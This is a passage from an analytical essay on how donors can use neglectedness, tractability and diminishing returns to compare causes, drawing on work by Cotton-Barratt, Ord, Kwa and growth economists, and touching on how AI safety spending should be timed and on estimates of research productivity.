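Old work can also lose its value while the problem stays the same. If yearly spending is a constant *R* and a fraction *δ* of past work becomes obsolete each year, the stock of useful work levels off at *R*/*δ*. With $100 million a year and 10% obsolescence, the stock never exceeds $1 billion. After 50 years, total spending will be $5 billion, and a donor who enters that total in the box model will overestimate how much has been explored by a factor of about five.

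If spending grows at *f*, the useful stock is *R*/(*f* + *δ*). Obsolescence shrinks this stock, so an extra dollar is a larger share of it, but the dollar also loses its value sooner. For a solution that would come anyway, these effects cancel too, apart from the change inside the logarithm. The donor can therefore still divide by present yearly spending.

With a deadline they don't cancel, and obsolescence favours late work. Suppose the $29 billion still to come arrives evenly over ten years and work loses 10% of its value a year. The useful stock at the deadline is then about $19 billion. A dollar spent at the last moment is worth one nineteenth of the estimate based on past effort alone. Only 37 cents' worth of a dollar spent today will still be useful at the deadline, so that dollar is worth about one fifty-first of the estimate.

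The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He calls the problem nearsightedness, because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may learn that a different approach mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought such specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if done then rather than later. Over the 25 to 35 years he expected before most of the risk from AI, this is equivalent to losing 7–9% of its value for each year earlier it is done.

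Ord saw other reasons to work early. It is better to correct a mistaken strategy sooner, and people benefit for longer from skills and efficient organisations if they develop them at the start. An early hour spent on recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so doubling the staff near the deadline won't halve the time, though he was least sure of this factor. He concluded that people should concentrate on strategy, training and growth for about a decade, and do most of the specific research after that.

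Ord later added a note accepting Cotton-Barratt's argument as a further reason to do some specific research early, as a hedge against the risk arriving sooner than expected. He said the effect could be large. His original advice also depended on having decades to prepare. In *Broad Timelines*, he now emphasizes how little anyone knows about when AI will transform the world, and what this means for the whole portfolio of work.

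*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines many of these effects in one model. Each year, a single funder spends some money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and saves the rest. Research can go out of date as paradigms change, and influence can become more expensive as competitors arrive. Using their own inputs, Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders, who were then spending at most 3% of their capital a year, should spend at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%. The 35% rate was for a hard problem with AI likely by about 2030. For an equally hard problem with AI likely around 2050, the rate was 5–6.5%, because the funder has more time to save and prepare.

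They also admit that they model other people's research poorly, which is a serious weakness for long timelines.

In Cook and Corlouer's model, raising the funder's starting capital from $4 million to $40 million adds about 0.01 to the measure of success, which is roughly the probability that AI goes well. The next three tenfold increases add 0.05, 0.23 and 0.35. If returns were logarithmic, each increase would add the same amount. The average benefit per dollar still falls between the first tenfold increase and the last, but only about 35-fold, whereas the simple neglectedness rule implies a 1,000-fold fall. Cook and Corlouer assume that the chance of success follows an S-curve as preparedness rises, so a small budget stays on the flat early part. The comparison shows how much depends on that assumption, but it isn't independent evidence about the true shape of returns.

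## Why tractability looks similar across problems, and how the answer depends on where a problem's borders are drawn

A donor can use neglectedness to choose between different problems only if tractability varies much less from one problem to another than funding does.

The log-uniform prior gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a donor sees a chance *p* of a solution by the time cumulative effort reaches *y*, and spreads that chance evenly over the doublings between *z* and *y*. Then

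tractability at *z* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Multiplying this by ln 2, about 0.69, gives the chance that the next doubling of effort solves the problem.

| Upper bound, as a multiple of effort so far | Chance that the next doubling succeeds, if *p* is 100% | The same, if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 15% |
| 100 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 1 million | 5% | 2.5% |

The upper bound in the last row is 100,000 times as high as in the first, but tractability is still one-sixth as high. For tractability to fall from 10% per doubling to 0.1% through a change in the upper bound alone, the donor would have to believe that the solution could take 10^300 times the effort so far.

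Cotton-Barratt also worked out how much to spend on a problem if one funder pays for all the research and could otherwise earn 3% interest. The funder should continue until total spending equals the yearly benefit of a solution times tractability divided by 0.03. This budget only doubles between two quite different beliefs about how hard the problem is. It is about 2.4 years' worth of benefit with a 50% chance of success by 1,000 times past effort, and about 4.8 years' worth with a two-thirds chance by 100 times past effort.

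Tractability can still be very low for two reasons. The chance of ever succeeding, *p*, may be tiny, as with a perpetual motion machine. Or present effort may be far below the range where success is plausible, as with sending people to other stars. Cotton-Barratt accounts for the second case with a correction factor, *θ*, which is then close to zero. If a problem might be soluble and might also be easy, the only remaining factor is the logarithm, which he thinks will rarely change the answer by more than about an order of magnitude.

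### A hundredfold range

In a 2022 EA Forum post, Thomas Kwa argued that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability. He had noticed people accepting that one cause was 300 times larger than another, then replying that it might also be 100 times less tractable. Kwa thinks this is a much stronger claim than it seems.

Kwa takes a 10% chance of success per doubling of resources as a baseline. In the box model, this is the chance for a problem that people are sure to solve by the time effort reaches 1,000 times its present level. A problem ten times more tractable would be nearly solved after one doubling, and he thinks few large and neglected problems are that easy. A problem ten times less tractable would need about ten doublings, or 1,000 times the resources, for a 10% chance. Kwa thinks that with that much, humanity would have a far better than 10% chance of starting a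 Mars colony or settling the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. So he expects most problems that are soluble in theory to be more tractable than this.

80,000 Hours' scores allow for differences of eight orders of magnitude in scale, six in neglectedness and four in tractability. Kwa would reduce the tractability range to two or three orders of magnitude for problems that people spend time analysing. For the two diseases at the start, neglectedness alone gives a thousandfold advantage. If their tractability can differ by up to a factor of 100 in either direction, the next dollar still does more for the neglected disease, but it could do anywhere from 10 to 100,000 times as much.

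Most problems could be similarly tractable and still be hard to solve, because each doubling of a field's funding costs more than the last. Ten doublings take a $10 million field to about $10 billion, and a $10 billion field to about $10 trillion. This answers a commenter who wondered whether similar tractability would make most problems easy to solve.

One of Kwa's exceptions is work like hauling rubbish out of a backyard, where each load costs about the same however many have already gone. If the whole job costs $10 million and people have spent $1,000, doubling the effort solves only another 0.01% of the problem, far below the supposed range. For work like this, he would drop neglectedness and ask what share of the problem each dollar solves. Another commenter replied that even rubbish removal has diminishing returns, since only so many trucks fit in a backyard, but that affects the speed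 of the work more than the cost per load.

Problems that may be impossible are another exception. The laws of physics might forbid teleportation, which makes *p* small. Even if they allow it, nobody knows where to begin. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs ignored teleportation, time travel and antigravity because "we do not have an attack". The best approach to teleportation might be to study some branch of physics and hope for a new theory, which is unlikely to work. A commenter pointed out that Rob Bensinger had similarly described MIRI as seeing no promising angle of attack on the core of AI risk. If that view is right, the exception may cover one of the problems that people most often use the heuristic to prioritize.

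### What the range takes for granted

Kwa starts from logarithmic returns, and one reader asked whether he was assuming his conclusion. He answered that he was assuming a single problem's tractability doesn't change much with funding, and deriving that tractability doesn't vary much between problems. These are different claims, but logarithmic returns alone don't get him from the first to the second. Returns would also be logarithmic for a problem where each doubling of resources gave a 0.001% chance of a solution. Kwa excludes such problems by judging what humanity could do with 1,000 times the resources, so his range is only as reliable as that judgement.

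The box model offers limited support for Kwa's range. If the upper bound is a million times present effort, a donor who sets *p* at 20% gets 1% per doubling, which is Kwa's lower limit. Plenty of speculative research has worse prospects. The range is more believable for problems that someone has chosen to analyse, because people tend to discard the hopeless ones first.

Another commenter tested the range on a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. The student's chance of solving it in the next 100 hours is obviously less than 100%, and the commenter thought it was probably more than 1%, since the student might find some trick. A much lower estimate would need specific evidence, such as knowing that the mathematician John Conway had tried the problem and failed. Someone else replied that a student who had exhausted every tool they knew, and couldn't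 get hints or learn new material, might well have less than a 1% chance. The two cases differ in whether the student can find new approaches. A whole research field usually can, which supports Kwa's argument, but a field that has stopped producing new ideas is more like the student who has run out of tools.

Both arguments also assume that effort never does harm. A commenter gave the example of wild animals. Their welfare depends on complicated population changes that nobody understands well, so a donor may not know whether a project would help or hurt them. The commenter also cited the grantmaker Luke Muehlhauser as saying that nearly all the AI governance projects he looks into are about as likely to do harm as good. If a project has a 55% chance of doing good and a 45% chance of doing equal harm, its expected value is a tenth of what it would be if success were certain. As the two chances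 approach each other, tractability falls towards zero, and no amount of neglect makes up for it. Research could make it clearer whether a project would help or harm, though, and few people have studied wild animal welfare.

The most direct objection to the heuristic is that extreme neglect may itself be a sign of low tractability. Somebody might have a brilliant idea for reducing air pollution in China but be unable to spend money on it because of rules on foreign funding. One commenter investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors and rejected it after finding no organisations working on it. Donors could eventually create such organisations, but it isn't clear how much money or time that would take.

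A donor can allow for the chance that an untouched cause has no room for useful work by discounting its expected tractability. If only one in ten untouched causes has room, the average one is a tenth as tractable as it would otherwise be. That discount is large when the untouched cause is compared with one that has received a few million dollars, but it leaves most of the untouched cause's advantage over one that has received billions. The discount also matters less once a cause has some funding, since the first organisations will have discovered whether anyone can work on it.

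### Splitting a field

Neglectedness and tractability both depend on what a donor counts as one problem. A donor could treat climate change as a single problem or as separate problems in energy, farming, transport and so on.

Splitting a problem into parts doesn't change the value of the next dollar if benefits and spending divide in the same proportions and each part is as tractable as the whole. Suppose a full solution to a problem would be worth 100 units of benefit, and people have spent $1 billion on it. If the problem is split into ten equal parts, each has 10 units of benefit and $100 million of spending, so the ratio of benefit to spending stays the same.

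But the money might be concentrated in one part of the field. The next table compares the field with an equally valuable rival that has received less money, assuming that everything in the table is equally tractable.

| Problem | Benefit of a full solution | Spending so far | Benefit per $1 million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival field | 100 | $400 million | 0.25 |
| Whole field | 100 | $1 billion | 0.10 |
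| Crowded part | 60 | $950 million | 0.06 |
| Neglected part | 40 | $50 million | 0.80 |

The field as a whole is two and a half times worse than its rival, but its neglected part is more than three times better than the rival. Both results are correct because they describe different donations. The figure for the whole field applies to a gift split between its two parts in the present proportions, with 95% going to the crowded one. A donor who can choose a part has no reason to split a gift this way. However, the rival field may also have a neglected part.

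*Everything is neglected* (2026) argues that when a broad area such as climate is well funded but work on food systems within it isn't, the more specific comparison is usually better, because few donors are large enough to fund a whole sector. Linda Linsefors goes further in *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) and proposes counting the people or dollars devoted to a particular solution instead of a problem. By that measure, a donor might find good opportunities in a field that the usual scores would rule out.

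Specific comparisons can mislead, however, when work in one part helps another. Suppose half of the spending on the crowded part has also advanced the neglected part, perhaps because both needed the same basic research. The neglected part has then effectively received $525 million, not $50 million. Its ratio falls from 0.80 to 0.08, which makes the rival field the better choice again. A narrow border is appropriate only if work outside it hasn't already used up the opportunities inside.

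Splitting problems too finely gives absurd results. A critic of the framework imagines treating help for one poor person who receives no aid as a separate cause. Nobody has spent anything on this cause, so its ratio of scale to spending is infinite, even if helping that person costs as much as helping anyone else. The logarithmic assumption fails here because helping one person costs a roughly known sum, and that sum is no smaller when nothing has been spent before. A defender of the framework called this an edge case and said people can still usefully compare malaria with diabetes. That seems right, but it means donors have to choose problems that are large and uncertain enough for past effort to be informative.

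### Choosing what to compare with

The same spending on a cause can also look large or small depending on what a donor compares it with. *Everything is neglected* objects that a charity can always find something better funded to compare its cause with, such as the American ice cream market, at $15 billion a year. Comparing spending with what a cause ideally needs doesn't help either, because almost every cause gets less than that. The post recommends comparing only the causes that a donor is choosing between.

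A commenter on *Everything is neglected* suggested supplementing the heuristic differently, by comparing the effort so far with the effort a solution needs. Climate change has received much more effort than AI safety, but perhaps not a larger share of what it needs. If a donor could estimate the required effort well, this comparison would be a better guide than neglectedness. But a donor with a log-uniform prior doesn't know the required effort.

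Part of the difficulty is that people use "neglected" in several senses. Oesterheld distinguishes three:

- Adding resources to the cause would allow people to carry out more of the promising interventions.
- The donor cares about the cause much more than the rest of society does.
- Few people or dollars currently go to the cause.

The first comes close to the marginal return, which is what the donor wants to know. The other two are easier to measure, but they matter only as evidence about the first. *Everything is neglected* relies on something like the second when it suggests looking at groups on the edge of a donor's moral concern, such as people abroad or unpopular animals, because most other donors will leave them out. This may be a good way to find causes with little funding, but the donor still has to find out whether anyone can help those groups cheaply.

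Oesterheld's point that causes differ in size also applies to how a problem's borders are drawn. Comparing the money in a narrowly defined cause with the money in a broad one makes the narrow cause look better, even if the best remaining opportunities in each are equally good.

People may also choose borders that make tractability look constant. Fin Moorhouse, who wrote *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, suggested in a comment on Kwa's post that people tend to define a problem so that it is mostly unsolved, but not so vast that nobody could make noticeable progress on it. Fewer than 10% of people in the world are undernourished, yet hardly anyone thinks of global undernourishment as more than 90% solved. Once most of a problem is gone, people treat what remains as the whole problem.

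Suppose doubling the effort would solve 1% of the original problem, and 90% of it is already solved. The same doubling would solve 10% of what remains. Redefining the problem as the unsolved part makes it ten times smaller and ten times more tractable, which leaves the good done per dollar unchanged. But if people keep redefining problems this way as they shrink, tractability seems to hold steady even where returns are falling faster than logarithmically. Some of the similarity that Kwa observes could therefore come from how people define problems.

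Another commenter gave an extreme case. Suppose a researcher will solve AI alignment after 20 years of work. Today's work is the same whether the problem is all of alignment or only the part the researcher will finish by tomorrow, so the next hour is equally valuable for both. But the second problem is far smaller, so it must be far more tractable. Kwa replied that a log-uniform prior assumes people don't know how long the work will take, but in this example they do. His reply explains this case, but people often choose a project because they think they can finish it.

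### When every part is needed

The way a problem is divided also affects which prior expresses ignorance about its difficulty. One donor might have a log-uniform prior over how hard it is to develop a vaccine. Another donor with the same information might divide the work into finding a target, a formula that the body tolerates and a cheap way to make it, and have a log-uniform prior over the difficulty of each part. The two donors would then disagree about how fast returns fall.

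Suppose the difficulty of each part ranges over six orders of magnitude, the difficulties are independent, and people put equal effort into all three. Let *q* be the chance of solving one part by a given level of effort. The chance of solving all three is *q*³, so

marginal chance of solving the whole = 3*q*² × marginal chance of solving one part

When effort on each part rises from 16 to 256 times the lower bound, the marginal chance of solving one part falls 16-fold. But *q* doubles from 20% to 40%, because effort is now eight doublings above the lower bound instead of four. That makes *q*² four times as large, so the marginal return on the whole problem falls only four-fold.

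| What a solution requires | Fall in marginal return as effort rises 16-fold |
|---|---|
| One part | 16-fold |
| Both of two parts | 8-fold |
| All of three parts | 4-fold |
| All of five parts | None |
| Any one of three approaches | 29-fold |

The last row is the opposite case, where the three lines of work are alternatives. Returns then fall faster than the simple rule implies, because another line of work may already have succeeded and made the extra effort unnecessary.

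When a problem has three necessary parts, tractability rises as people spend more. Judged at the outset, doubling spending from 16 to 32 times the lower bound adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a complete solution, and doubling it from 256 to 512 times adds 2.7. As in Davidson's example with several missing parts, this happens because the whole problem is as hard as its hardest part. People therefore need to spend about 58,000 times the lower bound on each part for an even chance of finishing, compared with 1,000 times for a problem with a single part.

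Cotton-Barratt notes that combining tasks can also make difficulty easier to predict. An editor can estimate the time needed to proofread a book more accurately than the time needed for one page, because slow and fast pages average out. This averaging works when no single page can take up most of the time. When the difficulty of each part could vary by a factor of a million, the hardest part usually accounts for most of the total, so very little averages out.

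The donors therefore can't both be right to use a log-uniform prior unless the parts' difficulties are linked. If all three parts were certain to be equally hard, the whole would have the same log-uniform prior as each part. In most problems the difficulties are probably linked to some degree, so returns probably fall by a factor of between 4 and 16. A fourfold error is tolerable in a rough comparison, but the error grows with the gap in effort. As effort rises from 16 to 65,536 times the lower bound, returns fall 4,096-fold under the simple rule and 256-fold with three independent parts.

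A donor who can identify separate obstacles, and has reason to think that solving one wouldn't help much with the others, should estimate the difficulty of each separately. If the donor sees only one large unknown, there is little reason to divide it into parts.

### Estimating cost-effectiveness directly

Critics have drawn a more radical conclusion from the way the three factors cancel, which is that we might as well skip them and estimate the marginal return directly. They point out that we could equally write the good done per dollar as good done per dragon in Westeros, the setting of *Game of Thrones*, times dragons per dollar. The dragons would cancel too, but including them would add no information. The critics also argue that anyone who can fill in scale, tractability and neglectedness must already know the marginal return.

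Oesterheld makes a milder version of this point. If the three factors are defined in a suitably idealised way, their product is the expected value, but then they are no longer heuristics, and the definitions probably don't match how people use the factors. *Replace Neglectedness* proposes replacing neglectedness with MacAskill's "leverage". But leverage compares the next unit of work with the average unit, so a donor would still need some idea of how returns fall.

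Defenders reply that people often find the separate questions easier. Most people wouldn't know how to estimate how much good another $1,000 for technical AI safety research would do, but they might have some idea of how valuable a solution would be, how much is spent on the field and how much difference 10% more money would make. One critic answered that the last question is no easier than how much difference another $100 would make, since both depend on how much it would take to solve the problem.

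The log-uniform prior gives the defenders a better answer. If a donor knows only that a problem is probably soluble and that its difficulty is very uncertain, tractability is likely to be between 2% and 30% per doubling of resources. No such estimate exists for the number of dragons, or for the share of a problem that $100 would solve. Splitting the marginal return into factors is useful to the extent that one factor varies little and the others are easy to look up. The critics are right that the factors add nothing when tractability might be anything, as with a problem that nobody has a plan for solving.

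Direct estimates work best when people know what they are buying. Jason Matheny estimated that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would have an expected cost of $2.50 per year of life saved. A donor can compare that with the same figure for bednets without knowing how much anyone has spent on asteroids, but would need to check that nobody else was about to pay for the system.

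Neglectedness is harder to leave out for research. The economist Lant Pritchett compared research on economic growth with programmes for very poor households that produced about $1.72 of benefit per dollar. If the world has 40,000 economists who each cost $150,000 a year, it spent $300 billion on them over 50 years. China's change of economic strategy brought perhaps $14 trillion in extra output. One critic of the three-factor framework used these figures to make a direct estimate. If the economists' only effect was to make that change 4 percentage points more likely, the expected gain was $560 billion, or $1.87 per dollar.

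The $1.87 is the average return on the whole profession, but a donor can fund only the next economist, so the apparent case for growth research still depends on how crowded economics is. If returns were logarithmic from the first $1 million onwards, the marginal return after $300 billion would be about a thirteenth of the average, or 15 cents, and the household programmes would be much better. The critic chose 4 points as a low figure and thinks economists probably achieved much more, so growth research could still be the better choice. But to defend that conclusion for the next dollar, the critic would need an assumption about diminishing returns, which the heuristic supplies.

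Direct estimates can also be extremely uncertain. A commenter on *Everything is neglected* calculated that a programme to stun shrimp before slaughter could be from 0.0017 to 1,670 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The millionfold range came from a single choice about how steeply an animal's capacity for welfare rises with its number of neurons. The three-factor framework has the same uncertainty in its scale term, so the wide range isn't a reason to prefer that framework. But it suggests that a donor comparing people with shrimp should worry less about tractability than about how much a shrimp's welfare matters.

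Several critics would keep the framework for a first look at a long list of causes, when nobody has time to estimate the cost-effectiveness of each. A donor can rank the causes by scale divided by spending, then ask whether differences in tractability could plausibly reverse the order. If Kwa's range is about right, a cause that leads by a factor of several hundred will usually stay ahead, provided that the two problems have comparable borders and neither is one of his exceptions. The 15- to 25-fold difference in funding between climate change and factory farming is too small to decide between them, so a donor would have to look at what particular projects cost and achieve.

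## What growth economics and long records of research output show

The field model predicts that a field with logarithmic returns will produce the same number of results each year if effort grows exponentially. People can check this prediction against history.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the opposite direction in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. He observed that first-rate discoveries had accumulated at a steady pace while the resources going into science grew exponentially, and inferred that returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt found Rescher's work only after his own model had led him to the same law, which makes the agreement a little more impressive than if he had built the model to fit Rescher's data.

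### Discoveries, drugs and production costs

Cotton-Barratt adds examples from outside pure science. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line, even though companies' spending on developing them has grown exponentially. He doesn't claim that this is all because the easy drugs came first. He also shows how to use the law to make a forecast. If funding for medical research grows by 3% a year and the research adds six months of healthy life per decade, each 3% increase adds 0.6 months and a doubling adds about 14 months.

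In a related pattern, known as the experience curve, the unit cost of a good tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time firms double their production of it. Cotton-Barratt derives this from logarithmic returns and two further assumptions. The first is that firms put effort into learning in proportion to how much they produce. The second is that the effects of separate improvements multiply, so two ideas that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. Each doubling of production then yields the same number of improvements, and each improvement cuts the cost by the same percentage.

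If chip production also grows exponentially, we get something like Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Cotton-Barratt therefore thinks the same process may explain both why chips improve so fast and why new drugs come so slowly. The two look so different partly because people count drugs one at a time but measure chips in doublings.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's law on 19th-century mathematics and physics. He compared the number of first-rate contributors to each subject with the total number working in it. A logarithm fitted both subjects except in their early phases, when a square root fitted better. A donor who applies the simple rule to a young field could therefore exaggerate the effect of a 100-fold increase in effort by a factor of ten. The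 field model also implies that returns fall more slowly at the start.

Rescher explained his law by the limits of scientific instruments. Mathematicians hardly use instruments, yet Wagner-Döbler found no difference between mathematics and physics on his measures. This is a reason to prefer a more general explanation, such as a wide spread in how hard problems are.

However, the results depend a lot on what people count. In Wagner-Döbler's data, output grew more slowly the higher he set the standard of quality. When he counted new formulas, theorems and axioms of any quality, returns in mathematics were constant or even increasing. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. If historians tend to remember about the same number of great mathematicians from every decade, whatever they achieved, the straight line reflects historians' habits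 rather than progress in mathematics.

Even a perfect count would leave Rescher's inference fairly weak. When effort grows exponentially, steady output fits logarithmic returns, but it also fits the view that extra effort makes no difference. For example, if regulators could process only a fixed number of drugs a year, total approvals would rise in a straight line however much companies spent. To tell these explanations apart, we need data from periods when effort grew faster or slower than usual. Wagner-Döbler found that the relationship between the logarithm of manpower and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly, which he attributed to cycles in scientific progress.

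Nobody assigned the effort at random, either. Scientists move into fields that are going well, which makes returns seem to fall more slowly than they do. Governments sometimes spend more because progress has stalled, which makes returns seem to fall faster. Funding changes unrelated to a field's prospects give better evidence, but they are rare and usually cover much shorter periods.

### Research effort and growth rates

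Economists have studied a similar question using measures of technology instead of counts of discoveries. In many of their models, the growth rate of technology is the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. If that productivity were constant, twice as many researchers would bring twice the growth rate. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones proposed a more general knowledge production function, in which past progress can make further progress harder or easier. A common version is

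growth rate of *A* = *cR* / *A*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is yearly research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent *β* sets how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. If it is zero, the same effort always brings the same percentage growth.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated research productivity by dividing growth rates by research effort. They measured effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the wages of skilled workers, which gives a rough number of researchers. They did this for the US economy as a whole and for narrower cases such as computer chips, crops, medicine and individual firms.

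"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort had generally risen steeply while research productivity had fallen. In the US economy, effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Productivity fell by more than effort rose because growth also slowed. For chips, growth did not slow, but keeping pace with Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

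The chip figures allow a rough estimate of *β*. While effort rose 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a million-fold. The growth rate stayed the same, so *A*^*β* must also have risen 18-fold, and

*β* = ln 18 / ln 1,000,000 = 0.21

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which estimates how much AI researchers could speed up technological progress, uses a *β* of 2.4 for the whole economy. It also raises the number of researchers to the power 3/4, because each one adds less when more of them work at once. When effort grows steadily over a long period, the two together are equivalent to a *β* of 3.2 without the adjustment. Research effort grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2015, so these values imply productivity growth of about 1.3% a year.

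With these two values of *β*, each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip takes about 16% more research than the one before, while each doubling of productivity in the economy takes about nine times as much.

### From yearly growth to cumulative effort

The production function describes growth per year, but the heuristic concerns returns to cumulative effort. To get from one to the other, multiply the growth rate by *A* to find the yearly increase in *A*, then divide by the yearly effort *R*:

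d*A*/d*z* = *cA*^(1 − *β*)

This is what one more unit of effort adds to the level of technology. If *z* includes all the effort that went into reaching the present level, adding up these gains gives

*A* = (*βcz*)^(1/*β*)

and taking logarithms gives

ln *A* = (1/*β*) ln *z* + a constant

The last line again gives logarithmic returns, but in percentage improvements to *A*. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies *A* by the same factor, and the next unit of effort improves it by a proportion 1/(*βz*), which is the *k*/*z* of the earlier sections with *k* = 1/*β*. The level of *A* follows a power law, so each unit of effort adds less to *A* than the one before if *β* is above 1, and more if *β* is below 1.

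People may also have started with some technology that required no research. This has the same effect as research effort already spent, so percentage gains fall slowly at first and only later approach the one-over-effort law.

Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity is falling therefore doesn't contradict increasing returns in the level of technology, as long as *β* is between 0 and 1.

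### The dispute over Moore's law

A commenter on the EA Forum cited these falling figures as evidence that research has diminishing returns. He was replying to a critic of the heuristic, who thought the chip data didn't show this. Doubling the number of transistors now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but it also adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many per year. The critic argued that people who want to do good should care about levels, such as the number of lives a treatment saves, not percentages.

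Both describe the same curve. With a *β* of 0.21, the number of transistors grows as cumulative effort to the power 4.8, so the number added by the next unit of effort grows as effort to the power 3.8. When effort increases 18-fold, the number added grows by roughly the critic's figure, while the percentage gain from the next unit falls 18-fold.

The table applies the formula to the two cases above and to a good whose cost falls by 20% each time production doubles. For that good, *A* is the amount a dollar buys and effort is cumulative production.

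| What improves | *β* | *A* after cumulative effort doubles | Change in what the next unit adds to *A*, if effort grows tenfold | Change in the percentage gain from the next unit, if effort grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 0.21 | 27 times as high | Rises about 6,000-fold | Falls tenfold |
| A good that gets 20% cheaper | 3.1 | 25% higher | Falls 4.8-fold | Falls tenfold |
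| Productivity in the US economy | 3.2 | 24% higher | Falls 4.9-fold | Falls tenfold |

Whether a donor faces diminishing returns depends on how much good a given level of *A* does. If every doubling of *A* adds the same amount of good, returns are logarithmic whatever the value of *β*. If every doubling instead raises the total good by a fixed percentage, returns diminish when that percentage is smaller than the percentage increase in research needed for each doubling. Returns to chip research have therefore diminished if doubling the transistors on a chip raises the total benefit of chips by less than about 16%, and increased if it raises the benefit by more.

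The chip data can't settle which of these is true without an estimate of what transistors are worth. A chip with a million times as many transistors is surely not a million times as useful, so the critic's 58,000-fold increase greatly overstates how much the benefit grew. But at 16% per doubling, a million-fold increase in transistors would make chips only 18 times as useful, and many people would say that chips have improved by more than that.

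The case for logarithmic returns is better for research that raises incomes. Cotton-Barratt cites evidence that quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. If so, each doubling of income adds about the same amount to a person's well-being, and research that raises productivity across the economy has logarithmic returns in well-being. *Should-Read*, Equitable Growth's short comment on Bloom and colleagues' paper, questions the use of percentage growth as the benchmark. It also says it is unsurprising that innovations do less for people's "utility" now that people are so much richer. That second remark is a good reason to use the percentage benchmark when the aim is well-being.

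The critic is right that a life saved is worth the same however many others have been saved before. But a donor would then need records in levels, and a count of approved drugs is closer to such a record than a count of transistors is. Drug approvals are one of the series that look logarithmic in levels.

If we measure tractability by percentage gains, the table gives 4.8 for chips and 0.31 for the economy. This 15-fold difference is well within Kwa's hundredfold range, but it is as large as some of the funding differences that people use to choose between causes. The percentages also refer to different things, and making everyone 1% richer does far more good than putting 1% more transistors on a chip.

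### Whether research productivity has really fallen

All of this assumes that *β* is above zero. If research productivity hadn't fallen, *β* would be zero and *A* would grow exponentially with cumulative effort. Even the percentage gain from the next unit of effort would be the same in a crowded field as in a neglected one. Critics of Bloom and colleagues are therefore also, in effect, questioning one of the heuristic's main empirical supports.

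A post on Nintil, a blog about science and technology, criticizes the data on chips by showing that the result depends on which companies count as part of the industry. The fall in research productivity is much steeper when Intel dominates the figures. Bloom and colleagues use a baseline near the middle of their alternatives, not the most dramatic one. But the blogger also suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. This matters to a funder because a new laboratory could do much better than the industry's record implies if Intel had become inefficient, but would face the same difficulty as Intel if ideas had become harder to find. The blogger does think that physics has run short of easy discoveries.

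*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the search for ideas from the growth that follows. It finds that firms' patents per unit of R&D have, on average, risen over the last four decades. Firms whose patenting grows faster also tend to have faster growth in labour productivity. This relationship has been fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain has declined.

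If this is right, dividing growth by research effort can make research look less productive than it is. Suppose 100 researchers add 1 percentage point of growth and other causes add 2. Later, 200 researchers add 2 points and the other causes have disappeared. Growth per researcher has fallen by two-thirds, although each researcher achieves as much as before.

Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Firms can patent more because they have more ideas or because they have become more willing to patent small ones. The steady link between patents and productivity makes the second explanation less likely, but that link comes from comparing firms that chose their own research budgets.

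*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It finds that in American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the productivity gain from a 1% increase in R&D grew much larger, and the marginal return on R&D rose sharply. The paper argues that growth in the wider economy was still slow because new ideas now make rivals' technologies obsolete sooner.

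A firm's gain is then partly its rival's loss. Returns to individual firms can rise while the economy gets less from each researcher, so this finding and Bloom and colleagues' finding could both be true. A donor who wants to increase the total benefit should give more weight to the figures for the whole economy. Faster obsolescence also means that past effort counts for less.

Ideas might also be as easy to find as ever but harder to bring to market, as Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests. An extra dollar might then do more good by helping to bring an unused discovery to market than by funding the search for a new one, so a donor would want to know how neglected each activity is.

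*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes an alternative in which discoveries don't get harder to find. The growth rate rises with the logarithm of the number of researchers at work. The next researcher still adds less in a crowded field, but only because of how many others are working at the same time. Someone who believes this version should divide by present yearly effort and ignore past effort. Ignoring past effort makes the most difference for an old field that now has few researchers.

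### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have recently applied the same equation to the software behind AI. They usually measure progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

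If efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, the exponent that links efficiency to cumulative effort is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. It is about 0.31 for the US economy and about 4.8 for transistors. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, relies on earlier estimates of around 1.25 for several kinds of software, including computer vision and chess programs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI.

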